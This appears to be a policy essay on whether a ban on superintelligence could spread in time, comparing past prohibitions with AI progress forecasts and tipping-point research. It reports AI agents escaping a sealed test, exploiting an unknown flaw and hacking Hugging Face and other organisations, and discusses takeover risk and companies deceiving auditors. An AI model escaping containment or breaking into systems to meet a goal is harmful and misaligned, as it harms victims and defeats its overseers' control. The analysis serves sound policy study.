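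Governments could instead set limits on what models can do. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before later training. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out drawbacks. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites Kaplan's data, in which three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit on loss alone could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry greater risks.

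Direct tests of ability have their own problems. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. They work at METR, which tests how long a task AI models can complete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR estimated one Claude model could complete tasks of 16 hours or more, about the most METR could measure without creating new tasks. Such tests also come too late to enforce a rule against the training itself.

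Another possibility is to check how companies use their chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job its chips run, who ran it and why, and publish the totals. In their example, a slowdown cuts research to make models more capable from 66 percent of a company's computing to 20 percent. They concede that companies could cheat the basic version of this system, but they think additional measures could let auditors keep the error to about 6 percent, even if a company tried hard to deceive them.

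This would help most where companies want others to believe them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* explains that the company already publishes some of these figures and plans to let independent evaluators work inside it with broad access to its data. Logs can't reveal an undeclared data centre. To find one, governments would need to trace chips from the factory, and even a good record of new chips would miss many that buyers already have.

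## Whether a prohibition could spread in time

Governments would need years to trace the world's AI chips, and campaigners would probably need longer to persuade most people that building superintelligence is wrong. They may not have that long. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, warned in November 2026 of a high risk that AI will take over within three years. The first Quaker committee against the slave trade lobbied for three years with little result.

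### How long earlier prohibitions took

The table dates each campaign from its first lasting organisation and treats a law as near-universal once only a few countries lack it.

| Practice | First organised campaign | First major law | Near-universal law | Years from campaign to near-universal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trade | 1787 | 1807 (Britain) | 1890 | 103 |
| Slavery | 1823 | 1833 (British Empire) | 1970 | 147 |
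| Duelling | 1809 | 1602 (France) | No clear date | – |
| Footbinding | 1874 | 1912 (China) | 1912 (China only) | 38 |
| Land mines | 1992 | 1997 (Mine Ban Treaty) | Not reached | – |

Most of these dates are open to argument. Denmark decided to end its slave trade before Britain did. The count for the slave trade ends in 1890, when 17 governments, including the Ottoman Empire's, agreed in the Brussels Conference Act to suppress the African trade, but a stricter count might end with the League of Nations' Slavery Convention of 1926. The count for slavery itself ends with Oman's abolition in 1970, although Mauritania didn't abolish slavery until 1981. That count could start with the founding of an antislavery society in Philadelphia in 1775, which would make it almost two centuries long.

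Duelling fits the table worst, because the laws came long before the campaign. The 1809 date is for an association in New York, but a group of French nobles had signed a pledge against duelling in 1651. Most European states had outlawed it by the eighteenth century, long before gentlemen there stopped. Uruguay legalised duelling in 1920 and banned it again in 1992. The Manchu rulers banned footbinding in the seventeenth century, before the 1912 date, but those bans failed, and an imperial edict of 1902 only urged people to stop.

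The table includes only campaigns that achieved something, so it makes prohibitions look quicker than they usually are. But a ban on dangerous AI could do a lot of good well before it was universal. It would need the United States and China first, and two governments can move quickly when they are frightened, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after the Cuban missile crisis.

### The pace of AI

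METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given reliability. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the time horizon at 50% reliability, on tasks that are mostly software, was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models.

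A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. If that continued, models would handle 270-hour tasks, nearly seven working weeks, by late 2027. Over five years, the time the land mine campaign took to get its treaty, the horizon would grow more than 100,000-fold. The trend probably won't hold that long, but even the fastest campaign in the table was slow compared with it.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way, but that is only about four months of progress at the current pace. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited stronger people to time the harder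 tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

A more serious objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI. At 80 percent reliability, the projected horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold error is about five doublings, so at METR's rate it would set the projections back by only about a year and a half. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. This matters more for campaigners, because they could have many more years if real work keeps lagging.

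Forecasts of when AI will become dangerous differ by decades. Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" and people who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen fighting the US military (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). He sees "meaningful risks even in the next six to 12 months" (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). In an interview, he estimated a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). He wants AI companies to stop work on better algorithms now (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026).

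In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers. They work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Until recently, its most bullish member put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50 percent. Their forecast and Christiano's one-in-three estimate both assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so a successful ban would not prove either wrong.

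Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026, is at the other end of the range. Its median expert gave an 80 percent chance that artificial general intelligence will exist before 2100 and expected it in 2050 if it does. The experts put a quarter of the probability before 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave a median of 2047.

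The gap arises partly because the survey asked about a product on sale that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI could take over without meeting that standard, for example from inside the company that built it. The panel was also too cautious about the near term. Its median expert expected the longest horizon at 80 percent reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey had closed. This is a reason to discount the later dates somewhat, though it is weak evidence about jobs unlike programming.

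### Tipping in the laboratory and in Sudan

A norm can change much faster than one would expect from the table if a small group can get everyone else to switch. Damon Centola and colleagues tested this in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people up and showed each pair a photograph of a face. The two earned money if they gave the face the same name and lost money if they did not. Nobody could see what the whole group was doing, but each group soon settled on one name.

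The researchers then added activists who always gave a different name and who made up about 15 to 35 percent of the members, depending on the group. The activists converted almost nobody when they were less than about a quarter of the group, but usually won over nearly everyone once they reached a quarter. In one case a single extra activist made the difference.

The participants had no reason to prefer one name to another. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (2021), James Andreoni and colleagues studied the harder case, in which people come to prefer a new rule but are penalized for acting differently from others. Groups of 20 people chose repeatedly between two options. The option everyone started with gradually became worse for more and more of them, but anyone whose choice did not match a partner's was penalized. In 96 percent of cases, a threshold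 model like the one that explained why duellists waited for one another correctly predicted whether a group would abandon the original option.

Many groups kept an option that harmed most of their members. This happened even when members set the penalty for nonconformity themselves, because they set it too high. Helping members see that others would also gain from changing led most groups to abandon the harmful option, which is one reason to publish what AI company employees privately think. The people who changed first tended to be more willing to take risks and to dislike conforming.

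Evidence from outside the laboratory is less encouraging. Gerry Mackie also applied his argument about footbinding to female genital cutting, which he thought parents continued so that their daughters could marry. If he was right, nearly all the families in a community should cut their daughters or nearly none should, because a mixed community would shift toward one or the other. Charles Efferson and colleagues tested this in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira (*Female Genital Cutting Is Not a Social Coordination Norm*, 2015). Families there paint a girl's feet with henna when they have her cut, usually shortly before she starts school, so the team could estimate the rate by looking at new pupils' feet instead of relying on what parents said. Rates varied smoothly across communities, and families who cut their daughters lived beside families who did not.

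Defenders of the tipping theory can reply that families marry across villages, so a village may be the wrong group to measure. They can also reply that when people's thresholds differ widely, a group can settle at a point where only some of its members have changed. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the theory much less useful to a campaigner, who could no longer count on a committed quarter of the group to bring along the rest.

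These findings don't transfer easily to governments. A quarter of the UN's members is about 48 countries, and more than 100 have supported a law on autonomous weapons, but Russia and the United States still don't. The people in Centola's groups counted equally and lost nothing by switching names. The activists also followed instructions, whereas a government in their position would face costs and elections.

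Unlike laboratory subjects, governments can sign a treaty that binds nobody until enough others have joined. This removes the fear of going first, but it can give every holdout a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and it is still not in force.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Many people who want a ban expect a frightening accident to bring one about where petitions have failed. Something close to such an accident happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing some of its most advanced models in a sealed environment when an agent escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. *OpenAI AI agent escapes test, hacks Hugging Face platform* (FBC News, 2026) reports that the agent was trying to achieve its test's goal. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over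 Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the agent used a previously unknown software flaw and that OpenAI's staff did not notice for several days. OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident" (quoted in Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets.

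Politicians reacted within two days. On July 23, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The bill cites the attack and would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems. Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reports that members of a Senate subcommittee later wrote to Altman demanding answers.

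Other companies then disclosed similar incidents, which ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) lists. Anthropic's models had hacked three organisations during tests, Google's had hacked three companies in May, and one of Meta's had hacked another company. Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics portal in June. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after finding that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on US government websites, and later delayed releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. Without the first disclosure, the public might never have learned of some of these cases.

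OpenAI also changed how it works. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) covers the tighter safeguards it announced in August. By November, according to *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026), the company was monitoring every internal use in which a model had access to tools, and had concluded that isolated environments alone could not contain its best models. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company also asked California to strengthen its AI safety law. Stricter rules would bind OpenAI's competitors too.

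The attack did not halt work on more capable AI for long. By early December OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the model it had delayed, and Congress had passed none of the main bills on frontier AI. September's diplomacy produced talks and a voluntary accord. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the duty to report incidents under European law covered this attack but might not cover the next one.

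Opponents of regulation also moved quickly. Within a week of the disclosure, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and others had signed a letter urging the US government not to ban models that anyone can download, and dozens of companies had formed an alliance to build open-source tools for cyberdefence. Hugging Face, the victim, did not ask for a ban, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, thought existing hacking laws were probably enough (Bolt, 2026, *Even After an AI Cyberattack*).

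After an accident, people know that something went wrong, but they still have to decide what the offence was. A supporter of a ban can see a machine that its makers failed to control, while a security engineer can see a badly built test environment, which is easier to fix.

### Whether alarm lasts

The economist Anthony Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that public alarm usually fades once people realise how much they would have to give up to solve the problem. Alarm over nuclear testing lasted for years and then faded. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test scattered fallout on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. More than 30 million Japanese signed petitions against the bomb. The test ban came nine years later, partly because further tests kept putting radioactive strontium into milk and children's teeth. Underground tests frightened fewer people, and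 both superpowers exploded more bombs after the treaty than before it.

Governments acted much faster after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. In September they adopted a convention requiring countries to warn one another of nuclear accidents. But they could still run the same reactors, and the last one at Chernobyl operated until 2000. The American and Chinese channel for AI incidents is a similar response, quick to agree on because it requires so little of either country.

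A prohibition that spreads quickly can still be deeply held. Footbinding disappeared from some districts within a generation and never came back, while slavery persists in Mauritania despite more than forty years of laws against it. A parent gained nothing by returning to footbinding when others had stopped, but a government that doubted the danger of superintelligence could gain a lead by breaking a ban.

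Scientists have once halted a line of research quickly. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and as far as anyone knows, they did. Seven months later, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with safety rules, which regulators relaxed over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. The biologists had promised only to wait, and few of them had companies or armies depending on their results.

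A temporary halt of this kind would be very valuable if Christiano is right about the next three years. If the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are closer to the truth, a ban that governments adopted in a panic in 2027 would have to last more than twenty years, as chips got cheaper and leaders changed, before the danger it was meant to prevent arrived.
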